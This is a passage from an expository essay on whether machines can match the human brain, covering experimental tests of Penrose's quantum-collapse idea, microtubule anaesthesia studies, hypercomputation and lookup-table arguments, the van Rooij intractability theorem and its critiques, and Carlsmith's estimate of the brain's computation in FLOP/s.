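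The team placed a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where a mountain blocks almost all cosmic rays. Over about 62 days they recorded 576 events in the chosen energy range, compared with the 506 they expected from known sources of radioactivity. They concluded that *R*₀ is larger than 0.54 × 10^−10 metres, with 95% probability.

Penrose had suggested using the actual quantum spread of the nuclei, which is about 0.05 × 10^−10 metres in the germanium crystal. For that width, the team's formula predicts about 144,000 extra events, but the experiment found only about 70. This clearly ruled out Diósi's dynamics combined with Penrose's choice of width.

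Later detectors have strengthened the result. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and other members of the original team, report that the Majorana Demonstrator raised the lower limit on *R*₀ to about 0.87 × 10^−10 metres. XENONnT, a dark matter detector, has raised it to 4.5 × 10^−10 metres. Curceanu and colleagues emphasise that these experiments don't test Penrose's formula on its own, because his argument doesn't predict any radiation. A theory with the same collapse times but different dynamics could also predict less radiation than Diósi's.

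The limits do create a problem for combining Orch OR with Diósi's dynamics. The estimate of 500 milliseconds is based on mass concentrated in tiny nuclei. Spreading each nucleus over at least 4.5 × 10^−10 metres would greatly reduce *E*, so the collapse would take far longer.

### Anaesthetised rats

Anaesthetics remove consciousness, so Orch OR predicts that they act on microtubules. Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College tested this in rats with epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan, Huang and colleagues measured how long eight male rats could breathe the anaesthetic isoflurane before they stopped turning over when placed on their backs. The researchers taking the measurements didn't know which drug the rats had received.

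After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (p = 0.0016), and seven of the eight took longer. The main weakness is that every rat had its control sessions before its drug sessions, and rats can become tolerant to isoflurane with repeated exposure. In four rats that Khan and colleagues tested without the drug, the time also increased by 69 seconds, though over about 70 days.

Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds in the main experiment. But when they left out eight extreme measurements, their 95% confidence interval for the whole effect was only 13 to 43 seconds. A tolerance effect of 40 seconds could account for most or all of that. An experiment that gave some rats the drug and others a placebo over the same period would address this.

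Other studies point in the same direction. A critical review, *Quantum theories of consciousness*, reports that researchers have broadly replicated the result with other drugs that act on microtubules. *Conscious active inference II*, a later article from Wiest's laboratory, cites a study in mice as dramatic confirmation. It is reasonable to think microtubules may be involved in anaesthesia.

This would not show that microtubules carry out quantum computations. They also transport materials inside neurons, so drugs that affect them might change how neurons communicate without any quantum computation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be consistent with classical theories. They consider the experiment a stricter test of Orch OR because it specifically predicts a role for microtubules, while the classical theories make no prediction about them.

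Some evidence about quantum effects comes from isolated microtubules, where light can excite tryptophan, one of the building blocks of tubulin, and the energy can then pass from one tryptophan to another. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the energy travelled 6.6 nanometres on average, but only 5.6 nanometres with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. This fits the prediction that anaesthetics dampen such effects. But even 6.6 nanometres is less than the 8-nanometre length of one tubulin unit, and Orch OR needs a single quantum state to extend across billions of these units.

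### A quantum computer is not a hypercomputer

If later experiments found quantum computation in neurons, the brain would be a quantum computer, but an ordinary quantum computer can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. Its basic units are qubits, which can be in superpositions of 0 and 1. The state of *n* qubits corresponds to a list of 2^*n* numbers, and each step of the computation changes the list according to a fixed rule. A Turing machine can store this list and calculate the changes to any required accuracy.

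The difference is in speed and memory. For 50 qubits the list has about 10^15 entries, and for 300 it has about 2 × 10^90, far too many for any real computer to store. Quantum computers might therefore be much faster at some tasks. If brains used quantum computation, imitating them on ordinary hardware could take a great deal of time and memory, but it would still be possible in principle. The randomness of quantum measurements doesn't change this, since engineers can give an ordinary machine a source of randomness too.

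Evidence for quantum effects in the brain therefore supports Penrose's conclusion only if the collapse also has uncomputable outcomes. Timing the collapse of the tiny mirror could confirm his formula, but it wouldn't show that the outcomes follow an uncomputable rule, because they might still be random. Showing that would take a theory that specifies the rule and experiments that support the theory. The main reason for expecting such a rule is still the argument from Gödel's theorem, which depends on mathematicians knowing that their own reasoning is sound.

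## If the brain were a hypercomputer, could machines still match it?

Even if Penrose is right that neurons do something no Turing machine can, machines might still be able to do what people do. The tasks people perform are limited in size, which changes what "uncomputable" can mean for them, and engineers might be able to build machines that use the same process as neurons.

### Answering from a table

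The halting problem is uncomputable only because it covers infinitely many programs. A single question with a definite answer is always computable. For example, nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. Similarly, for any finite list of such questions, some table contains all the right answers, and a program can look them up.

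With an alphabet of 100 symbols, including a blank to fill out shorter questions, there are 100^1000, or 10^2000, possible questions of up to 1,000 characters. A table could in principle list each question with the answer a particular person would give. To cover a conversation, the table would treat everything said so far as the question. Such a table could exist even if the person's brain were a hypercomputer, because it records only the answers, not how the brain reached them.

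Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses this argument against Penrose. He applies it to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Aaronson allows up to 10^20 bits of conversation, far more than people need to decide that someone is conscious. The lookup table is still finite, so even a finite automaton could use it. He concludes that if anything prevents computers from passing the test, it isn't computability. Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, makes the same point in a review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose presumably couldn't understand a sentence that took 100,000 years to pronounce, so he could answer only finitely many questions.

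The argument extends beyond typed text. Block (1981) argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that rounding off everything the senses detect would not change behaviour if the rounding were fine enough. A robot would then face only finitely many possible sequences of sensations in a given time, and a table could specify a movement for each. Noise in neurons makes the claim about rounding more plausible, since it would blur very fine differences anyway.

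Nobody could build these tables. Aaronson cites an estimate that no observable process can involve more than about 10^122 bits, which is enough to store a one-bit answer to every question of 61 characters. Block assumes that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, each with 10^15 meaningful possibilities, so there are 10^1500 possible conversations. If the machine stores only one reply to each remark, only the judge's 50 sentences add possibilities, but there are still 10^750 conversations to store. A machine that matches human behaviour might therefore be impossible because of its size, but not because the behaviour is uncomputable.

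### Is a table intelligent?

Block described such a machine to show that behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. In his version, programmers write out every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. The machine finds the conversations that begin with what the judge and the machine have typed so far, picks one and prints the next sentence. Block thinks it is about as intelligent as a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability.

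Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's argument, replying that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent. Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) also disputes it, arguing that no machine could pass the Turing test by memorising its answers. Block had already considered the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. He replied that it only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That reply defends his argument but doesn't help anyone build a machine.

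If the question is only what a machine can do, whether a table would be intelligent matters less. A table that contained the right answers would give them, with or without understanding. Penrose objected that a computer that stores a list of mathematical theorems could just as easily store a list of false statements, so the issue is how anyone knows which to trust. Aaronson thinks this objection gives up the claim that people can do something computers can't, and instead makes a claim about what happens inside them.

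Penrose does identify a gap, though. If only a person who understands mathematics could fill in the table, the table's existence doesn't show that a machine could replace that person.

### Building with the same physics

Simulating a brain would take far less memory than storing a table of everything it might say. But if neurons use an uncomputable process, a digital computer can't simulate that process in full. The alternative is to build a device that uses the same process.

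In *The Singularity*, Chalmers's (2010) main argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the result will be artificial intelligence. He replies to Penrose that an artificial intelligence doesn't have to be a computer. Penrose thinks the brain works by physical processes, so his argument gives no reason to deny that engineers could build something that uses the same processes.

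Penrose doesn't think a digital computer could be intelligent, but he accepts that another kind of machine could be. In the Times Higher Education interview *The ascendancy of man*, he said that harnessing the right physics could in principle produce a genuinely intelligent device, which might not be biological. He added that nobody knows how to do this and that it won't be done "via computing".

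Turing had described a machine with an uncomputable part in his 1938 doctoral thesis. This O-machine is a Turing machine with an oracle, which answers questions that no Turing machine can answer in every case. To check whether a program halts, the machine writes the program's number and input on the tape between markers and enters a special state. The oracle then puts it into one of two other states, meaning "halts" or "runs for ever", and the machine resumes following its table of rules. If the program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halts only when it finds one, a single call to the oracle settles the conjecture.

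Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, suggests that the brain might be an O-machine. The mind would then still be a program, but one with a basic operation that ordinary computers lack. Copeland also thinks that engineers may one day build O-machines. He recalls that Turing, before electronics made smaller machines practical, said a universal Turing machine would have to be as big as the Albert Hall. This comparison makes O-machines seem more feasible than it should, because people already knew that each basic operation of a Turing machine was physically possible. A clerk could carry them all out with pencil and paper. Nobody knows of a physical process that could carry out the extra operation of an O-machine.

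It is also doubtful that Turing meant O-machines as a model of the brain. *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect* quotes Davis's view that they were only a way to solve a technical problem about sets of whole numbers. Hodges, Turing's biographer, points out that Turing argued in 1950 that a machine with a fixed, finite memory could simulate the brain.

O-machines are also a problem for Penrose. An O-machine whose oracle decides which ordinary programs halt can't decide which O-machines of its own kind halt. A stronger oracle can decide this, but machines that use it have their own halting problem, and so on without end. Penrose acknowledged that his argument from Gödel's theorem applies almost unchanged to O-machines at every level, and he found this alarming. He suggested that human insight might not be equivalent to any O-machine.

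Copeland tried to place human insight between ordinary Turing machines and those with a halting oracle, where mathematicians have proved that other levels exist. But he found that Penrose's argument seems to rule out those levels as well. Even if Penrose were right, engineers could still try to reproduce the process in the brain. They would need to know how to make it happen, but they could do so without knowing its level in the mathematical ranking.

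### Could anyone detect a hypercomputer?

People would have to find an uncomputable process in the brain before they could copy it. Watching what brains do would not be enough to find one, because a Turing machine can reproduce any finite record of behaviour. Davis raised this objection to imaginary hypercomputers, and it applies to brains too.

Imagine a sealed box that answers halting questions. Running a program can confirm that it halts, but not that it never will. Mathematicians could confirm some of the box's "never halts" answers by proof, but not all of them.

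A long list of correct answers wouldn't settle the matter either, because an ordinary computer inside the box could produce them from very little stored information. Suppose people ask whether each of 1,000 programs halts, and the computer has stored only the number that do, which fits into 10 bits. It can run all 1,000 programs side by side until that many have halted, and the rest will never halt.

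This method can be extremely slow, so speed would be better evidence than the number of answers. Suppose the box took one second to answer questions about programs that run for billions of years before they stop, and mathematicians could prove its answers right. Ordinary calculation would then be unlikely to explain the answers, although the box might still be looking them up in a stored table. People have not shown that they can answer such questions this quickly.

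Brains might also use an uncomputable process without gaining any visible advantage. Maudlin imagines a mathematician whose brain runs through all the whole numbers and checks that each is the sum of four squares. No Turing machine can finish that search, but a computer can give the same answer because mathematicians have a proof that covers every number.

Physics could provide better evidence than behaviour. If a well-tested theory implied that neurons follow an uncomputable law, scientists would have a reason to believe this without observing a brain for ever. Some computable theory would also fit the same finite set of measurements, so scientists would have to compare the two on other grounds, such as simplicity, as they already do when several theories fit the same data.

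Konstantine Arkoudas, whom Broersma and colleagues cite, objects that physics can't settle what is computable, because computation involves interpreting physical states as symbols and interpretation isn't a concept of physics. Physics doesn't determine what a needle on a dial means, but once people agree that "left" means "halts", where the needle goes is a physical question.

### Cheap for brains, expensive for computers

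Someone who thinks hypercomputation matters can accept the table argument and still object that matching the brain could take a digital computer too long. An oracle could answer in one step a question that would take a digital computer longer than the age of the universe. If human abilities depend on steps like this, computers might be able to match them only in theory.

Aaronson suggests that Penrose should have argued that any program able to pass the Turing test needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test. The enormous table would then be close to the best possible program. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this claim and thinks that, even if it were true, nobody could prove it with present mathematics. He also mentions a variant by Gil Kalai, in which an efficient program exists but finding it takes exponential resources. Kalai's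 version doesn't require the brain to be a hypercomputer.

Language models are evidence against the first version. A transformer keeps the same weights however long a conversation gets, and doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation for attention, which is far slower than exponential growth. This shows that a program can hold long conversations without anything like a table of all possible ones, though it doesn't prove that a model can match a person in every conversation.

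Aaronson also looked for signs that people have such an advantage. One sign would be an ability to quickly solve NP-complete problems, a family of search problems, including large Sudoku puzzles, for which nobody knows a fast general method. But people who could do this should also be able to find the prime factors of enormous numbers, and computers are better at that than people are.

He considered two other possibilities. The first is that skills such as writing poetry are hard for computers for reasons unrelated to search problems. In that case, no efficient program could even recognise great poetry. If one could, writing a great poem would become a search problem, that of finding text the program classifies as great.

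The second is that people solve some search problems faster by noticing patterns. A person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 1,000, whereas the logic programs of 2011 tried one arrangement after another. Aaronson pointed out that anyone who relies on this has to explain why no efficient program could notice such patterns. That is harder to explain now that AI systems can solve difficult mathematical problems.

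Hardware could be an obstacle too. If a process in neurons depends on structures that only living cells can make, scientists could understand it and still be unable to manufacture a device that uses it in a factory. Brains show that such hardware can exist, but engineers might have to grow it from cells, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the result was a machine.

Hypercomputation in the brain would therefore stop digital computers from matching people only if three conditions held:

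1. The brain uses a process that no Turing machine can reproduce.
2. People need that process for some of the things they can do.
3. For at least some of those tasks, every digital program that does them well enough is too large or too slow to run, or too hard to find.

It would stop other kinds of machine only if engineers also couldn't build a device that used the process. The third condition matters most for digital AI, because if it fails, a computer can do the same tasks by other means, whatever happens inside neurons.

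## Two arguments that the brain is too complex to reproduce

Even if the brain is an ordinary computing system, engineers might never match it, because a program equivalent to a human mind could exist without anyone being able to find it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved this for programs that learn from human behaviour. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), Landgrebe and Smith argue instead that mathematics can't describe the brain well enough for a computer to reproduce what it does.

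How much these arguments matter depends on what engineers want to build. They could copy one particular brain, so that the machine does what that person would have done. They could build a machine that behaves like a typical human. Or they could build one that does the same tasks as well as people do, by any method that works. AGI requires only the last of these. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without copying any player, and its moves may look quite unlike a human's.

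### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and her co-authors imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect examples of human behaviour at will, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details. Ingenia may use any learning method, including one nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and her co-authors also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some program does produce the behaviour.

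To state the problem exactly, van Rooij and colleagues write each situation *s* as a string of *n* bits and each behaviour as another string of bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia receives a size limit *K* and a way of drawing examples from a distribution *D*. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, for which

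$$\Pr\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the score that random guessing would get. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, guessing scores 25%. The margin ε(*n*) can be small and shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than the inverse of some polynomial. With a margin of 1/*n*² and situations of 100 bits, a program that scored 25.01% would pass. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, and the probability of success can be as low as another margin of the same kind.

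Van Rooij and colleagues proved that even this modest problem is intractable, in the sense that it is NP-hard. A fast (polynomial-time) method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for NP-complete problems such as large Sudoku puzzles. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of *n* bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of at most a given size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable. A fast method for Ingenia's problem would solve it as follows:

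1. Give the method the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on new examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none exists.

If a perfect program exists, enough attempts with the method will almost certainly produce at least one program that beats chance. If none exists, there is nothing for it to find. A fast method for Ingenia's problem would therefore give a fast method for Hirahara's, which would contradict his result.

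Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys", which seem human in casual use but behave wrongly in exponentially many situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because engineers who could quickly model each human ability and quickly combine the models would have a fast method for the whole problem.

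### Does human behaviour include the hard cases?

The main objection to the theorem is that the labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source, while human behaviour comes only from people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof needs a method that learns from arbitrary distributions of data. A method that could learn only from human behaviour might fail on Hirahara's strings, and then step 1 would not work.

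Human behaviour has a lot of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar. Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would apply to other learning problems. If the situations were photographs and the behaviours were labels, it would prove that no fast method can learn to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but neural networks learned to do that in 2012. It would also prove that no fast method can learn the easy task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

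A small example shows how much the structure matters. Suppose each situation is a string of 20 bits, so there are 1,048,576 possible situations, and the right response to each is "yes" or "no". A learner sees the right responses to 100,000 situations and has to predict the rest.

If someone filled in the table by tossing coins, the learner can't use the examples to predict the remaining entries. It gets about half of them right by luck, and each additional bit doubles the size of the table. Suppose instead that the response is "yes" whenever one particular bit is 1, and the learner only has to find out which bit. Each example rules out about half of the wrong candidates, so after 10 examples the chance that any are left is only about 2%. Once none are left, the learner can fill in the whole table. Each additional bit adds only one candidate.

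The learner succeeds because it considers only rules of the right kind. Of all the possible tables that agree with its 100,000 examples, exactly half contain "yes" for any given new situation, so a learner with no preference among tables could do no better than guess. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias. Guerzhoy's example is convolutional networks, whose design suits natural images.

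But a simple rule can be hard to learn. A short program could scramble each string with a secret 256-bit key and take the response from the result. Cryptographers design such programs so that the output looks random to anyone without the key, and there are about 10^77 keys to try. With long enough strings, no known method could learn to predict the responses in practice. Ingenia's method must handle such cases, because the theorem requires it to succeed whenever a suitable program exists.

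Human behaviour seems much closer to the one-bit rule than to the scrambled table in one important way. People usually respond similarly to similar situations, while a good scrambling program gives unrelated responses to strings that differ by a single bit.

Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions from which a program can draw examples in polynomial time. Guerzhoy answers that these still include much behavior that no human would show, such as producing strings of gibberish. Van Rooij's paper also presents the theorem as a lower bound on the real difficulty, since real engineers have worse data than Ingenia. But Ingenia's problem is harder than theirs in another respect, because it includes distributions unrelated to people.

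One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the hard cases too. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the examples include what people write down along the way, and that the task may become unnatural if they don't. For example, no learner can predict a message that someone has encrypted with a secret random key, but neither can another person.

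Any repair must also deal with the fact that complexity theory measures how long a method takes to run, not how long people take to discover it. If Ingenia had to match only actual human behaviour, the method "print the program that produces it" would be very fast. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that such a program exists, and the theory doesn't require anyone to know it. A repaired theorem would have to cover a range of possible minds and then show that the hard ones are relevant to ours.

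Existing systems also seem to beat chance on ordinary text, which is all the theorem requires. Almost no random string of 20 letters is a sensible reply to a question, so a language model that replied sensibly one time in ten would be far above chance. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the problem may be solvable for very simple situations, and they cite studies in which closer testing revealed errors that people don't make. But a system can make such errors and still beat chance. Even so, no finite number of tests can refute a theorem about how difficulty grows.

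A 2024 report in Neerlandistiek of a talk by van Rooij presents the theorem as holding without additional assumptions about the class of models. Van Rooij and Guest advise researchers to treat AI systems as decoys that cannot scale. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. The theorem doesn't settle how hard it is to imitate people, and it doesn't cover machines that reach human ability without imitating anyone.

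### Can mathematics model a brain?

According to Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Smith, a philosopher, think the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. This would take a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves. They argue that no mathematical model can predict a complex system like the brain well enough. Their argument doesn't rely on a theorem about learning.

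Simon (2023), in a review of the first edition, lists the seven properties that make a system complex in their sense:

- **Evolutionary character:** the system gains and loses elements, and the types of element can change.
- **Element-dependent interactions:** different elements interact in different ways, as different proteins do in a cell.
- **Force overlay:** all four fundamental forces of physics act together.
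- **Non-ergodicity:** averages don't predict the path that the system takes.
- **Drivenness:** a supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
- **Context-dependence:** the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing.
- **Chaos:** small differences at the start can lead to large differences later.

Language gives a simple example of non-ergodicity. An average over everyone in the world would describe a person who speaks a little Mandarin, a little Spanish and a little Finnish. But someone who grows up in a Finnish village will probably speak Finnish for life, and won't pass through all the other languages. To predict what this person will say, one has to know their history.

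Chaos can appear in a simple rule. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. If two starting values differ by one part in ten billion, the difference roughly doubles at each step on average. After about 33 steps, the two sequences have nothing obvious in common. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely gives only about ten more steps of useful prediction. If brains are chaotic in this way, nobody could predict a particular brain's exact behavior for long.

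Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility but don't prove it. They compare their claim to the halting problem, which has been proved unsolvable, but they only survey existing methods and explain why each falls short. This shows at most that emulating a brain is impossible in practice with current mathematics. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but such a machine would violate known laws of physics, and nobody has identified a law that AGI would violate.

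Smith says in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. His book with Landgrebe cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport answers that people who lived before calculus could not have imagined it either. He adds that a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite rejects the view that these systems are incomprehensible and calls them "algorithmic".

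A computer can simulate a system without a formula that predicts its future, by starting from the system's present state and calculating small changes one after another. According to *Toward a formal theory for computing machines*, a Turing machine can simulate any physical system whose defining equations are known. The chaotic rule above takes one line of code to simulate. Nobody knows all the equations for a brain, and any simulation of one would have to approximate them, so the question is how good the approximation must be.

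### Another hurricane, not the same one

Simon's answer depends on whether the aim is to reproduce a particular system or to make another of the same kind. Meteorologists can't predict exactly when and where a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, a computer that runs the chaotic rule from a slightly wrong starting value will soon get every later number wrong, but about half of the numbers will still be above 0.5, as in the original sequence.

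Similarly, a machine could have human-level intelligence without doing exactly what any existing person would do. Chaos is an obstacle to copying someone's mind so precisely that the copy always makes the same choices, but it matters much less for building another intelligent mind. Neurons are noisy, so even a real brain's intelligence doesn't depend on following one exact course. If the noise in someone's brain had been slightly different this morning, they might have chosen different words at breakfast, but they would be no less intelligent.

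Landgrebe and Smith could reply that intelligence itself depends on the brain's complexity. Simon considers this possible but unproven, and he doubts that such a dependence would rule out computers. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, can arguably have all seven properties within the simulation, and neural networks have several of them during training. He also questions whether healthy brains are chaotic, because some evidence suggests they are only close to chaotic.

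Landgrebe and Smith also argue that an intelligent machine would have to cope with complex systems in the outside world, such as the weather and the stock market, and that it could do so only with models that nobody can build. But people don't have such models either. Simon points out that computer models, for all their faults, are probably the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes. Rapaport similarly replies that Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which no human driver has.

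Rapaport goes further and argues that a perfect model might be a hindrance. Anyone who acts in the world has to ignore most of it, and a mind that tried to take account of every detail would never act. He also rejects the premise that emulating the brain is the only route to intelligence. Engineers can build a system without a complete mathematical description of it. Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that nobody can fully model include steam engines and computers, which people already manufacture.

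The publisher says that the second edition keeps the same core argument. Landgrebe and Smith say in its description that it includes a chapter on the status of physics and applies the argument to large language models such as ChatGPT. These models pose a problem for the first edition's claim that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to a conversation as a whole. Rapaport thought in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he denied that it understood what it was saying.

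### Turing's Wager

Turing described a related difficulty in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017) recount in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* that he wrote a short program for the Manchester computer that took in one number, did some calculations and gave back another. He wagered that nobody could work out the calculations from the numbers alone, even in a thousand years. A brain has tens of thousands of sensory inputs and does far more complicated calculations, which should be even harder to infer.

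The difficulty comes from the number of possible programs. There are more programs of just 300 bits than atoms in the observable universe. Computers can now test candidates far faster than anyone could in 1950, but Thwaites and colleagues think this makes little difference when there are so many. Measurements inside the brain help more, because they rule out candidates that give the right answers in the wrong way. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have this advantage, since the examples in the theorem contain only behaviour.

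Thwaites and colleagues still expect a complete mathematical description of the brain to take a very long time. They note that the Human Brain Project, to which the European Commission awarded a billion euros in 2013, had to scale back its plan to simulate a whole brain after scientists criticised it. They don't think modelling the brain is impossible, and recommend concentrating on particular medical uses and on the basic principles of how the cortex works.

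The wager is a good argument against recovering a person's exact mental program from their behaviour, but a weaker one against imitation, because many programs can behave alike and an imitator needs only one. In 2017, Thwaites and colleagues gave face recognition as an example of something extremely hard to describe mathematically. But engineers have built face recognition systems by training networks on photographs, without first finding the equations the brain uses.

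In the same paper, Turing suggested that engineers could start with a machine like a child's mind and educate it without having to decipher an adult mind.

### Evolution and childhood

Children learn to behave like people within about twenty years by observing how others behave. They also learn by acting and seeing how others respond, which Ingenia's method cannot do. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a newborn's brain physically implements a method that can learn actual human behaviour. This is strong evidence that human behaviour isn't like the scrambled table, at least for a learner with the right inductive biases.

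Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that finding those biases is the hard part. Evolution took a very long time to produce the newborn's brain, and engineers don't know how to write an equivalent program. That is a serious practical objection, but the theorem doesn't show that the search is intractable. Evolution didn't have to solve Ingenia's problem either, because it had no existing human behaviour to match. It kept whatever helped animals survive and reproduce. In this respect it was more like an engineer trying to build a capable machine than one trying to imitate people.

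Evolution also produced brains without a mathematical model of them, and parents have intelligent children without being able to predict their behavior. Neither process involved inferring the rules of an existing mind, which the wager requires. A child who learns chess from her grandfather doesn't work out what his neurons are doing, and she may become a better player than he is.

Landgrebe and Smith can fairly answer that evolution and parents make living brains, not computer programs. These examples show that an intelligent system can be produced without first modelling it, but not that a digital computer can be such a system. Simon mentions neural organoids, small assemblies of living nerve cells that researchers can program, as a fallback in case computers can't be complex enough.

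Evolution is weaker evidence of how hard the task is. It took billions of years and enormous numbers of animals, and engineers can't search on that scale. Its success on Earth also doesn't show that success was likely, because only planets where evolution produced intelligence have anyone to ask how likely it was. Childhood learning is better evidence on this point, since almost every child learns to talk and to reason about new problems.

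## How much computation the brain performs

Even with the right program, a machine needs hardware fast enough to run it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) used the brain to estimate what speed would be enough. He worked for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI systems might match people. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists.

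Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can do, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a scientific paper within a week. He assumed that some program could do these tasks and left consciousness aside. He estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough, rather than the minimum, so a better design might need far fewer.

### From spikes to operations

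The method Carlsmith trusts most counts the signals between neurons. A neuron fires by sending a spike, a brief electrical pulse, down a fibre that branches to many synapses. At each synapse, the spike can release chemicals that slightly raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron, which fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. Processes inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals that cell sends to other cells, so a computer model can leave out anything that doesn't affect those signals.

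The brain has about 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in total. Carlsmith estimates that a spike reaches each synapse 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, and he allows 1 to 100 FLOP for working out the effect of each arrival. Multiplying the three ranges gives

$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1) \times (1\text{ to }100) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

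Many older estimates assumed much higher firing rates, often around 100 spikes a second. The main reason to doubt them is the energy that firing uses. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire only about 0.16 times a second on average. An average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 a second would use more than the whole body. Electrodes also tend to pick up the busiest cells, and by one estimate more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may fire too rarely for recordings to detect. If the true average were 10 spikes a second, the top of Carlsmith's range would rise to 10^18.

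One operation per spike is enough if all that matters is how much the spike changes the next neuron's voltage. The computer adds the synapse's strength to a running total. The numbers don't need to be very precise, because noise limits how many different strengths a synapse can have. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information, or about 26 strengths, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough.

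The figure of 100 allows for complications. For example, the channels that let charged particles into the receiving cell open and close gradually. Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOP per spike to reproduce a response that lasts about 20 milliseconds.

The estimate also assumes that a synapse requires no computation while no spike is arriving. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, this means 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, although a synapse that receives one spike a second has no spike to process in 999 of every 1,000 steps.

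### Working out when a neuron fires

The brain has far fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, so simulating the neurons can take about as much computation as simulating the synapses. The amount depends heavily on the model.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A unit that clips negative values to 0, as in artificial networks | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
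| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 every millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 every tenth of a millisecond | 10^17 |
| Deep network by Beniaguev and colleagues | 10 million every millisecond | 10^21 |
| Detailed model of a neuron with all its branches | Perhaps 10 billion every millisecond | Perhaps 10^24 |

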